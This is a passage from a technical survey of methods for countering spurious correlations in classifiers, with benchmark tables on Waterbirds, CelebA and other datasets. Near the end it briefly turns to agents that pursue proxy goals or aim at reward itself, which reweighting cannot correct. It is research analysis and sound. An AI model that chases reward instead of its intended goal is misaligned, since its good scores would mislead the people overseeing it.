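where a smaller $\tau$ concentrates the weight on fewer images. On Waterbirds, the average weight, relative to uniform weighting, was 10.19 for waterbirds on land and 0.31 for landbirds on land. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" is compared with real waterbirds on land, and it gets a low weight because its features are far from theirs.

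Jo and colleagues compared methods when the flipped labels affected every stage of training. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| RAD with label correction | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Optimal transport | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

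Automatic feature reweighting refits the last layer with more weight on high-loss examples. Group DRO also did badly, even with group labels for the training data. Label correction lost much of the advantage it had with a cleanly trained network. On CelebA, optimal transport was again best at every noise rate, with 78.2% at 30% noise.

The differences grew when only minority labels were wrong. At a noise rate of 60% in the Waterbirds minority groups, label correction fell to 7.5%, while optimal transport reached 78.3%. A majority vote among neighbours cannot recover the right label when most of the neighbours are mislabeled. Optimal transport can still use its clean reference set, but needing that set is its main drawback. The Waterbirds validation set has a quarter as many images as the training set, and each needs a correct class label and a group label.

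### Hard examples and sensitivity to blur

A correctly labeled majority image can also have a high loss, for example if the bird is small or half hidden. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* finds that common measures of an example's difficulty depend largely on its spurious features and reveal little about how hard the core feature is to learn. Its method scores the two kinds of difficulty separately and selects informative examples both with and without the spurious correlation. According to the paper, ordinary ERM outperformed existing methods when trained on only the selected examples, which made up as little as 10% of the training data.

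Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for minority examples after training has finished, so there is no need to choose when to stop the first model. By then the loss is near zero on every example, but the network may have fitted the majority images with a shared rule and memorised the minority images one by one. Kumar expected memorised predictions to be more fragile, and so blurs each training image and checks whether the predicted class changes. Within each class, the images whose prediction changes form one group and the rest form another. A new network is then trained with all groups equally represented.

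On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for about 70% of the images in each minority group, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. It flagged 462 images, including 169 from minority groups, for a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6%. JTT's error set had a recall of about 49% and a precision of about 46%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% with ERM to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar balanced the true groups.

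These results come from one dataset and one random seed, and Kumar did not compare the method with others under the same conditions or vary the amount of blur. Blurring may also suit Waterbirds unusually well, because it removes the details of the bird but preserves the colours of the background. It would be less useful if the spurious attribute were a small detail, such as a metal token in an X-ray. Kumar also did not test the method with flipped labels. Networks have to memorise mislabelled majority images too, so blurring might flag those along with the minority images.

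## Retraining only the last layer on balanced data

Last-layer retraining keeps a network trained with ERM and replaces only its final layer, using a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. On the four standard benchmarks, it either beat group DRO or came within three points of it. This suggests that networks often learn the core feature even when their predictions depend on the spurious one. However, a new last layer can't use a feature that the network never learned, and in a test on medical images, the retrained network still seemed to rely partly on the spurious attribute.

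### Deep feature reweighting

In an image classifier, every layer except the last forms the feature extractor, which turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z(x)$, called its features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With two classes, the prediction is the sign of $w \cdot z(x) + b$, where $w$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, changes only $w$ and $b$:

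1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary, unbalanced training set.
2. Freeze the feature extractor and discard the last layer.
3. Take held-out data with group labels, usually the validation set, and subsample every group to the size of the smallest.
4. Fit a new last layer to the features of these $m$ examples by logistic regression:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)}\right) + \lambda \sum_k |w_k|.$$

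The last term is an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The penalty matters because the balanced set is small. On Waterbirds, the set has about 500 images, while the standard network (ResNet50) has 2,048 features, so many different last layers would fit the images perfectly. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.9% to 87.7%.

Subsampling leaves out most of the examples in the larger groups, so Kirichenko and colleagues draw ten random balanced subsets, fit a layer to each and average the weights. For a linear layer, this is the same as averaging the ten outputs. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was about 85% for a single fit and 88.6% for the average of three.

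### Evidence that networks learn the core feature

DFR can work only if the frozen features contain information about the bird. To check whether they do, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background. They tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

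| Training images that follow the correlation | Ordinary test images | Background removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

With the background removed, all three networks did almost as well as one trained only on birds against grey, which reached 95.5%. The training data for the network in the last row included no birds on the wrong background, so in that data the background predicted the label at least as well as the bird did.

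The pattern was the same when the task was to classify the background and the bird was the spurious attribute. At 95% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% with the birds removed. The networks' output for a full image was also close to the sum of their outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. If the two contributions are nearly separate until the last layer adds them, a new last layer can increase one and reduce the other.

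However, much of what these networks represented about birds came from earlier training on ImageNet. A network trained only on ImageNet reached 88.7% on Waterbirds with a new last layer. One trained only on Waterbirds reached 53.9%, up from 6.9% before its last layer was retrained. The Waterbirds result therefore mainly shows that training on skewed data does not erase a network's existing useful features.

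CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images as Waterbirds, gives better evidence that networks can learn the core feature from skewed data. DFR raised worst-group accuracy there from 39.8% to 85.0% without any ImageNet training.

### When the core feature is missing

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the limits of this result on two-part images called Dominoes. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1. These digits are easy to tell apart and serve as the spurious attribute. The bottom half, which determines the label, shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the version. The networks started from random parameters, without pretraining.

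When the two halves agreed in every training image, all three networks relied entirely on the top half and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Kirichenko and colleagues then tried to decode the bottom half by fitting a logistic regression to the frozen features of group-balanced images. This worked well for the digits and clothes but failed for the cars and trucks.

A control experiment makes the success with the clothes less impressive. Kirichenko and colleagues trained another network only on the top halves and gave it a new last layer in the same way. It classified 92.5% of the digits, 92.1% of the clothes and 61.4% of the vehicles correctly, although its other layers had never trained on any of them. When the training data were perfectly correlated, decoding clearly beat this control only for the digits, at about 99% accuracy. The clothes may have been decodable only because features learned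 for one simple shape are useful for others.

A few training images whose halves disagreed made a large difference. When they made up 1% or 5% of the data, decoding beat the control in all three versions and was nearly as accurate as a network trained on the bottom half alone.

Accuracy fell more gradually on handwritten digits with spurious colours. DFR's worst-group accuracy was 91.6% when colour and label agreed in 95% of the training images, 80.4% at 99.5% and 77.3% at 100%. A network trained without the correlation reached 94.5%. The original networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0% at both 99.5% and 100% agreement.

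### Benchmark results

The table compares the original ERM networks with the same networks after DFR.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR | Average, ERM | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Unlike group DRO, DFR needs group labels only for the validation set. It also takes little compute, because the features can be computed once and stored. Average accuracy fell by about one to five points.

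Retraining more of the network made the results worse. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% with a new last layer, 83.0% with a new final block of layers, and 77.8% when the whole network was trained from scratch on the balanced data. On Waterbirds, training from scratch gave only 35.6%, because a few hundred images are enough to fit a linear layer but too few to learn what birds look like.

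Subsampling mattered too. When Kirichenko and colleagues kept all the CelebA validation images and sampled each group equally often, worst-group accuracy was 67.7%. That version also lacked the L1 penalty and the averaging, but each of those accounted for only a few points in the separate tests.

### Held-out data and reused training data

The data for the new last layer should be data that the feature extractor has not trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three arrangements, with these worst-group accuracies:

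| Dataset | Held-out data | Reused training data | Training data, minority groups withheld from the extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.9% | 90.2% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 88.3% | 80.7% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 74.7% | 71.5% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 70.1% | 58.0% | 66.5% |

Reusing training data to retrain the last layer causes problems because the network has already fitted those examples. If it has memorised an image of a waterbird on land, that image's features may point clearly to "waterbird" for reasons that don't apply to any other image. The last layer is then fitted to features that differ from those of test images. Plots of the Waterbirds features showed this difference for minority-group examples only when the extractor had been trained on them.

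In the last column, the feature extractor was trained without any minority examples, and the new last layer was trained on the withheld examples instead. More surprisingly, this worked better on three of the four datasets than training the extractor on them first. On CivilComments, a new last layer raised the original network's worst-group accuracy from 8.4% to 66.5%.

### Automatic feature reweighting

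DFR still needs group labels to build its balanced set. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, avoid this by using the first model's mistakes, as JTT does. Their method, AFR, trains a network with ERM on 80% of the training data and refits the last layer on the other 20%. Each example in this second part gets the weight

$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}},$$

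where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the first model gives to the correct class, and $\beta_{y}$ is one divided by the number of examples in class $y$. The constant $\gamma$ controls how strongly the weights favour poorly predicted examples. With $\gamma = 4.4$, a waterbird that the model gives a 5% chance of being one gets about 63 times the weight of a waterbird with a 99% chance.

Because the second part is held out, the first model can train until it fits its own data. It will still misclassify many minority examples that it hasn't seen, so it doesn't need to be stopped early, unlike the first model in JTT. On Waterbirds, the minority groups make up 5% of the images, but with $\gamma = 4.4$ they received 46% of the total weight.

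The new last layer, with parameters $\phi$, starts from the old one, $\hat\phi$, and minimises

$$\sum_i \mu_i\, \ell_i(\phi) + \lambda\, \|\phi - \hat\phi\|^2.$$

The penalty keeps the layer from losing accuracy on the majority groups in order to fit the most heavily weighted examples. AFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments. It was less accurate than DFR on all four, but it beat JTT on all except CivilComments and took only about 6% longer than ordinary training. Qiu and colleagues also tested AFR on chest X-rays from two sources, where the source was the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy was 4.4% for ERM, 56.0% for AFR and 59.8% for DFR.

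CelebA shows a limit of weighting examples by the first model's mistakes. That model did badly on blond men and on a second group with more than ten times as many images, and the larger group got most of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a separate network to find the best possible weights from the first model's predictions and the class labels, but even those weights could not balance the groups. With weights based on the true groups, the same last-layer procedure reached 86%.

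Like JTT, AFR is also vulnerable to wrong labels, and Qiu and colleagues still used group labels to choose $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) instead calculates how each example's weight affects the solution. This requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives, which is practical when only the last layer is trained.

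### Balance as the source of the gain

In some earlier experiments, retraining the last layer on held-out data helped even when that data was not group-balanced, which raised the possibility that retraining itself makes a model more robust. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected that the features of training images collapse onto a single point per class, dominated by the majority, while the features of held-out images stay spread out and lead to a better boundary. They found no such collapse, even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

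They then varied the group balance of the training set and the held-out set separately, from minority groups 5% the size of the majority groups to groups of equal size. Retraining improved significantly on ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. At a given balance, its worst-group accuracy was close to that of a whole network trained with ERM on data with the same balance, most clearly on CivilComments. Hill and colleagues conclude that AFR works because its weights partly balance the groups.

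This makes last-layer retraining somewhat less mysterious, but it supports the claim about features. If retraining only the last layer of a network trained on skewed data works about as well as training the whole network on balanced data, the skewed data cannot have damaged the features much. Hill and colleagues stress that there is still no substantial theory of why ERM learns the core feature along with the spurious one.

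### A test on skin images

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to a model that classifies photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Nearly half of the benign images show coloured patches stuck to the patient's skin, and no malignant image does. Le and colleagues digitally added patches to some malignant images to create the missing group for retraining and testing.

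| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that accuracy on the worst group rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst under ERM. After retraining, the worst group was benign lesions without a patch, so worst-group accuracy in the usual sense rose only from 64.4% to 77.7%.

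Le and colleagues also examined which parts of an image activated individual features. Some features responded only to the lesion and others mainly to the patch, and DFR gave zero weight to many of the patch features. A third kind responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch in images that had one. DFR kept some of these mixed features, and in some images the patch still contributed to the prediction. They conclude that the model remained susceptible to the spurious correlation.

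Mixed features are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because if one feature measures lesion plus patch and another measures only the patch, a linear layer can subtract the second from the first, leaving the lesion. Le and colleagues also caution that activation maps may be inaccurate and that their findings come from one medical dataset.

The accuracies are better evidence that the retrained model used the patches, though perhaps in a new way. Under ERM, patches made almost no difference to accuracy on malignant lesions, so the many errors there probably came from the shortage of malignant training images. After DFR, patches raised accuracy by 13 points on malignant lesions and 18 points on benign ones. A model that used a patch just as a sign of a benign lesion would have done worse on malignant lesions with patches. Perhaps the added patches looked different from the real ones, so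 the new layer could tell the classes apart by the type of patch. If so, the balanced set had introduced a spurious correlation of its own, but Le and colleagues did not test this.

### How far a new last layer can go

The most direct evidence that retraining the last layer is not always enough comes from Kirichenko and colleagues' own tests on ImageNet. Standard ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture, while people mostly go by shape. On images whose shape and texture belong to different classes, a standard ResNet50 followed the shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Retraining its last layer on images with the texture information removed raised this to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%, so retraining only the last layer achieved about a fifth of that gain.

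A poor last layer can also be the problem even when the features are good. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that fitting a linear layer favours features that vary a lot. Suppose that the bird feature takes the values ±1 and the background feature ±5. Reaching a margin of 1 takes a weight of 1 on the bird but only 0.2 on the background. The maximum-margin solution minimises the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 in the first case and 0.04 in the second, so it leans toward the background. In general, it minimises

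$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k},$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the data in direction $k$ and $v_k$ is the layer's weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance.

Whitening removes this preference by making the features uncorrelated and giving each a variance of 1. On Waterbirds, it raised the worst-group accuracy of a last layer fitted to the unbalanced training data by 13.5 points, without group labels or changes to the network. It also improved DFR and AFR on Waterbirds. The version of the validation set used there had only 13 waterbirds on land, so each balanced subset for DFR contained at most 52 images. On CelebA and MultiNLI, whitening made no significant difference to either method. Whitening helps only if the spurious attribute accounts for more of the variation than the core feature does, which may not be true of negation words.

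The recent tests cover newer architectures but not large language models. Hill and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their image experiments on a small vision transformer, and Holstege and colleagues used ResNet50 and BERT in their main experiments. *$A^2$* (2026) objects more generally that retraining and reweighting both act only after the spurious feature has entered the representation. Its own method acts on the input.

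### What this implies for other trained systems

These experiments show that a network can have a worst-group accuracy of 0% and still contain the information needed to classify most of that group correctly, so a model's errors are a poor guide to what it represents. It is therefore worth checking whether a trained system that relies on a shortcut also represents the right feature. If it does, but the feature has too little influence on the output, a small amount of balanced data may correct the behaviour. If it doesn't, as with the cars and trucks, the system needs further training on examples where the shortcut fails.

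All of these experiments used classifiers, so any extension to an agent's goals is conjecture. A mouse that always runs to the corner of the maze may still represent where the cheese is. If so, a small adjustment based on mazes with the cheese elsewhere might redirect it to the cheese. But a classifier's last layer is a single linear step from features to label, while an agent's goal may depend on computation spread across many layers, with no single layer to replace. Finding the cheese's position in the mouse's network would also not show that the mouse was looking for cheese, since the Dominoes networks represented the digits in the bottom half of the image but ignored them.

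## Group labels, tuning and what the benchmark scores show

When every method gets the same tuning, simple balancing does about as well as most of the more elaborate ones. Group labels help more in choosing the final model than in training it. Many of the gains in published comparisons therefore come partly from tuning, and some are too small to distinguish from chance because the smallest groups contain so few test examples.

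### Simple balancing under equal tuning

Idrissi and colleagues compared ERM, JTT and group DRO with four ways of balancing the data. They balanced either the classes, which takes no group labels, or the groups, by either resampling or subsampling. For every method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate, batch size and L2 penalty, and ran each combination five times. They kept the combination and stopping time with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

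The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent. The last column shows the average over the four datasets when the model was chosen by average validation accuracy instead.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average, chosen without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 57.9 |
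| JTT | no | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Class resampling | no | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Class subsampling | no | 82.4 | 79.9 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 | 45.2 |
| Group resampling | yes | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Group subsampling | yes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | yes | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Group DRO has the highest average, but its lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets it averages 81.3%, the same as group resampling and about a point lower than group subsampling. Idrissi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among these three methods outside MultiNLI. Group subsampling also trained faster, at 5 minutes per epoch compared with 39 for group DRO.

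JTT's advantage over ERM shrank from 16.2 points in the experiments of Liu and colleagues to 0.6 points here, mostly because ERM did much better. On CelebA, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 47.2% in the earlier comparison and 79.7% in this one.

The size of a reported gain therefore depends heavily on the baseline. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) take several baselines from earlier papers, including a score of 69.1% for ERM on Waterbirds. Their method, which penalises a classifier for relying on background differences within a class, reached 91.2%. That is 22 points above their ERM baseline but only 6 points above ERM as Idrissi and colleagues tuned it.

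Balancing also did well in a more recent comparison on text. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) studied datasets that combine two sources, such as clinical notes from different places. In training, the positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and in testing they reversed the ratio. Averaged over three datasets, worst-group accuracy was 65% with downsampling and 64% with upsampling, compared with 60% for DFR, 58% for JTT and 57% for both group DRO and ERM. But on one of the three datasets, which involved predicting patient deaths, both forms of balancing reached only 47%.

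### Group labels in model selection

The last column of the table from Idrissi and colleagues shows that worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 to 24.4 points when the validation set had no group labels for choosing a model. Group labels in training made less difference, since balancing groups instead of classes added 2.2 points with resampling and 9.2 with subsampling. Every method, including plain ERM, had a higher average with validation group labels than any method had without them.

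Validation labels matter this much because they are used to choose from a very large set of models. On Waterbirds, 50 combinations of settings and 360 epochs give up to 18,000 candidates for each method. Some of these rely much less on the background than others, even if nothing in their training objective discourages using the background. Group resampling did best when stopped after about 3 epochs, and group DRO after about 6. Accuracy was more stable with group subsampling, and the best model came after about 175 epochs.

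Choosing a model by average accuracy often means accepting lower accuracy on the worst group. In the Waterbirds experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, a standard ERM network had higher average accuracy than group DRO with group adjustments, but its worst-group accuracy was 30 points lower.

JTT trains without group labels, but the designer uses them to tune both of its stages, so describing it as using "no group labels" is inaccurate.

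Average accuracy is a particularly poor substitute for worst-group accuracy, though, so the drops in the table probably overstate what a careful designer would lose. Worst-class accuracy would at least show when a model neglects the rare class. On Waterbirds, even average accuracy gives some information about the groups, because the validation set splits each kind of bird evenly between backgrounds.

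### The statistics of a worst-group score

If a model's true accuracy on a group is $a$ and the test set has $n$ independent examples from that group, the measured accuracy $\hat a$ has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat a) = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

For the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/180} \approx 0.022$, or 2.2 percentage points. About 95% of test samples of this size would give a score within 4.4 points of the true accuracy. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images.

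| Images in the group | Standard error at 90% accuracy | Standard error at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 points | 32.4 points |
| 27 | 5.8 points | 8.8 points |
| 180 | 2.2 points | 3.4 points |
| 1,700 | 0.7 points | 1.1 points |

The error bars in most papers leave out the uncertainty that comes from a small test group. Idrissi and colleagues repeated each run five times, and their standard deviations reflect differences in the order of the data, the random subsamples and the starting values of the last layer. All five runs used the same test images, so more runs would not reduce the error from having only 180 blond men in the test set. Group DRO leads group subsampling on CelebA by 1.3 points, which is between two and three photographs if blond men are the worst group for both. Comparing two models on the same images removes some of the noise, because both tend to fail on the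 same hard images.

Taking the minimum over groups adds a bias. The smallest measured accuracy can never exceed the measured accuracy of any particular group, including the one that is truly worst. Its expected value is therefore no higher than the true worst-group accuracy:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_g \hat a_g\Big] \;\le\; \min_g a_g.$$

If a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of four groups, with 180 test images per group, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 87.7% because of sampling variation. With 16 separate groups of that size, it would average about 86.1%.

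The bias is largest when the groups have similar accuracies. If a model has 60% accuracy on one group and 95% on the others, the 60% group comes out worst almost every time, and the score is nearly unbiased. The score therefore slightly understates the advantage of a model that is about equally accurate on all groups.

Choosing the best of many models by validation score makes that score too high. If 50 models all had a true accuracy of 90% on a validation group of 180 images and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 95%. Testing the chosen model on new images removes this bias from the final score, but it doesn't correct the choice if that model scored best by luck.

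### A reproducibility study with very small groups

Delzer and Bender examined what happens when minority examples are scarce in the validation set as well as in training. They used five image tasks:

- **Squares:** the label depends on the brightness of a small square, and the spurious attribute is the brightness of the background.
- **Smiling:** the label is whether a CelebA face is smiling, and the spurious attribute is how opaque an added watermark is.
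- **Blond:** the label is blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender.
- **Camelyon17:** the label is whether a tissue image shows cancer, and the spurious attribute is a colour cast that depends on the hospital.
- **Follicles:** the label is the growth stage of an ovarian follicle, and the spurious attribute is its size.

The first four tasks each had two versions with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, 98% of each class followed the correlation, which left two minority groups, each with eight training and two validation images. In the asymmetric version, the correlation held in only one class, so there was one such group. Follicles kept its original 1,507 images.

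For each version, Delzer and Bender trained a small network with ERM from random starting parameters and then tried to correct it. Besides group DRO and DFR, they tested three methods that use explanations of the network's decisions:

- P-ClArC estimates which direction in the network's internal representation corresponds to the spurious attribute, and removes it.
- RR-ClArC keeps that direction but penalises the network for being sensitive to it.
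- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters each image until the network's prediction changes. If a teacher judges that the true class has stayed the same, the altered image joins the training data with its old label.

The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent. Every method that needs group labels uses the true ones. The averages in the last row come from the nine results above them.

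| Dataset | Uncorrected | Group DRO | DFR | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 50.3 | 4.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 4.8 | 34.1 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 42.7 | 1.5 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 39.4 | 35.8 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 |
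| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 43.0 | 41.8 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 53.9 | 23.0 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 75.6 | 60.5 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Average | 22.3 | 48.4 | 35.8 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 |

The results supported the general claim that correction methods help, since worst-group accuracy rose in 42 of the 45 cases. However, group DRO and DFR did not perform as strongly as they do on the usual benchmarks. CFKD did best overall, but it lowered worst-group accuracy on asymmetric Camelyon17, which Delzer and Bender could not explain.

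The comparison disadvantaged the two older methods, group DRO and DFR. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to a finished network whose training losses were often already close to zero, instead of training with it from the start. For DFR, they reused 32 training images instead of held-out data, and in most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, which left almost nothing to learn from. On Follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group, it achieved the highest worst-group accuracy of any method. CFKD used a teacher network trained on balanced data as a stand-in for a human expert. The study is therefore better evidence about what happens when data are scarce than about which method is best.

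The scarcity of minority images also made it hard to choose settings. Delzer and Bender selected models by average accuracy over the four validation groups, but with two images in each minority group, a model can score only 0%, 50% or 100% there. A model that is right half the time on both minority groups has a one in sixteen chance of classifying all four images correctly. Among 50 such models with independent errors, there is a 96% chance that at least one gets a perfect minority score.

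Some of the results look like this kind of luck. When Delzer and Bender replaced the true group labels with less accurate automatic ones, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on symmetric Smiling rose from 4.8% to 40.8%. RR-ClArC's rose from 53.6% to 75.2% on symmetric Squares, where the two sets of labels were nearly identical. For P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond, correcting the first layer of the network scored best on the validation images, but correcting the sixth scored best on the test images. Methods with many settings suffered most, because a longer search is more likely to find a combination that scores well by chance.

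### Current practice

Researchers now often state where a method uses group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts its baselines into three tiers. Group DRO uses the labels in training, JTT and DFR use them only in validation, and ERM and two clustering-based methods count as unsupervised. The two methods in the middle tier use the validation labels to very different extents, since JTT uses them to choose settings while DFR also uses them to fit its last layer.

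Wang and colleagues' ProME method uses validation labels even more heavily, although it trains its feature extractor without any. It uses the labels to track candidate networks, fit a balanced last layer to each, tune that layer's penalty and choose the best candidate. It compares candidates only after refitting the last layer, because a network with poor worst-group accuracy may still have the best features.

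At the other extreme, Kumar's blurring method uses no group labels at any stage. A compromise is to label a few examples and estimate the rest. In *SpurCon* (2026), Nadir, Levi and colleagues had experts annotate ten images per group. They averaged the features of the annotated images with each value of the spurious attribute, then gave every other image the value whose average was closest. They used these estimated labels for both training and model selection. On a measure where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, the estimates scored 97.3% for medical devices in chest X-rays and 80.9% for rulers in photographs of skin lesions.

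On the skin data, a plain linear classifier on frozen features was right on 98.2% of the test images but on none of the images in its worst group, so the worst group still needs separate attention in medicine. Weighting examples by the inverse of their estimated group's size raised worst-group accuracy to 58.6%, compared with 51.0% for JTT and 26.9% for DFR. On the chest X-rays, the same weighting reached 71.0%, compared with 57.3% for JTT and 58.6% for DFR. However, the weighted classifier used features from a network pretrained on medical images, while JTT and DFR used one pretrained on ordinary photographs, so the weighting may not explain the difference.

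Nadir and colleagues' full method, which also trains a small network to ignore the spurious attribute, reached 73.0% on the X-rays and 65.0% on the skin images. The smallest group in the skin test set, malignant lesions with a ruler, has only 27 images, so one image changes the group's accuracy by 3.7 points.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the methods that do best on one standard benchmark often do poorly on another. They propose three criteria for a valid benchmark and conclude that some existing ones do not measure performance meaningfully. They advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand. The results of Idrissi and colleagues include a mild case of this inconsistency, with group DRO leading by 8.4 points on MultiNLI but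 trailing group subsampling on Waterbirds.

Selection on validation data can also fail when conditions change. Tan and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy before their reversal poorly predicted worst-group accuracy after it. If each group combines one label with one source, changing only the proportions of the groups should not change accuracy within each group, apart from sampling noise. The mismatch therefore suggests that either the estimates were very noisy or the groups mixed labels.

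Even an accurate worst-group score measures only one kind of reliability. Some classifiers output a set of plausible labels that should contain the right one at a stated rate. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, tested an ordinary model that used the same threshold for including labels in every group. Its sets contained the right label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of the worst group. Setting a separate threshold for each group closed most of this gap under every training method they tried, without changing the model.

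A more basic objection is that each benchmark has one known spurious attribute, while real data can have many. Two classes and $k$ two-valued attributes make $2^{k+1}$ groups, so ten attributes would make 2,048. Waterbirds would then have about two training images per group on average, and many groups would be empty. Tan and colleagues raise the same problem for a single attribute with hundreds of rare values, such as a patient's other illnesses, because the rarest value limits the size of a balanced sample.

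Unplanned attributes turn up even in controlled experiments. When Delzer and Bender clustered their images by what had influenced the network, some Camelyon17 images clustered together because of a black bar that appeared only in the healthy class. The Blond images often clustered by background color instead of gender. Nobody had labeled either feature, so Delzer and Bender could not measure accuracy on the groups these features define.

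Correcting for one attribute may also make a model rely more on another. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) cites work by Li and colleagues showing this effect among shortcuts, and lists the interaction between shortcuts as an open problem.

Group balancing could cause this directly. Suppose 50 of the 56 images of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set carry a photographer's mark, compared with 5% of the images in every other group. In the original data, about 9% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds have the mark, so it is a weak clue. After the four groups are balanced, 47% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds have it. The background no longer predicts the label, but the mark has become a much stronger clue. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups might not reveal this if the mark is as common in the test images of waterbirds on land as in the training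 images.

Methods that do not rely on a list of attributes might avoid the problem. Delzer and Bender say CFKD could in theory correct for several attributes at once, because it can generate several versions of an image, each with a different feature changed, but they tested it with only one intended spurious attribute per dataset.

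## What diverging episodes can and cannot teach an agent

Training can steer an agent away from a proxy goal if some episodes reward the intended outcome but not the proxy. In one video game, a small share of such episodes greatly reduced the agent's pursuit of the proxy, which suggests that giving them more weight would also help. But reweighting can't correct an agent that aims at reward itself and correctly predicts what will earn it, because that agent scores well in every episode. Researchers disagree about how often training produces such agents.

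### CoinRun

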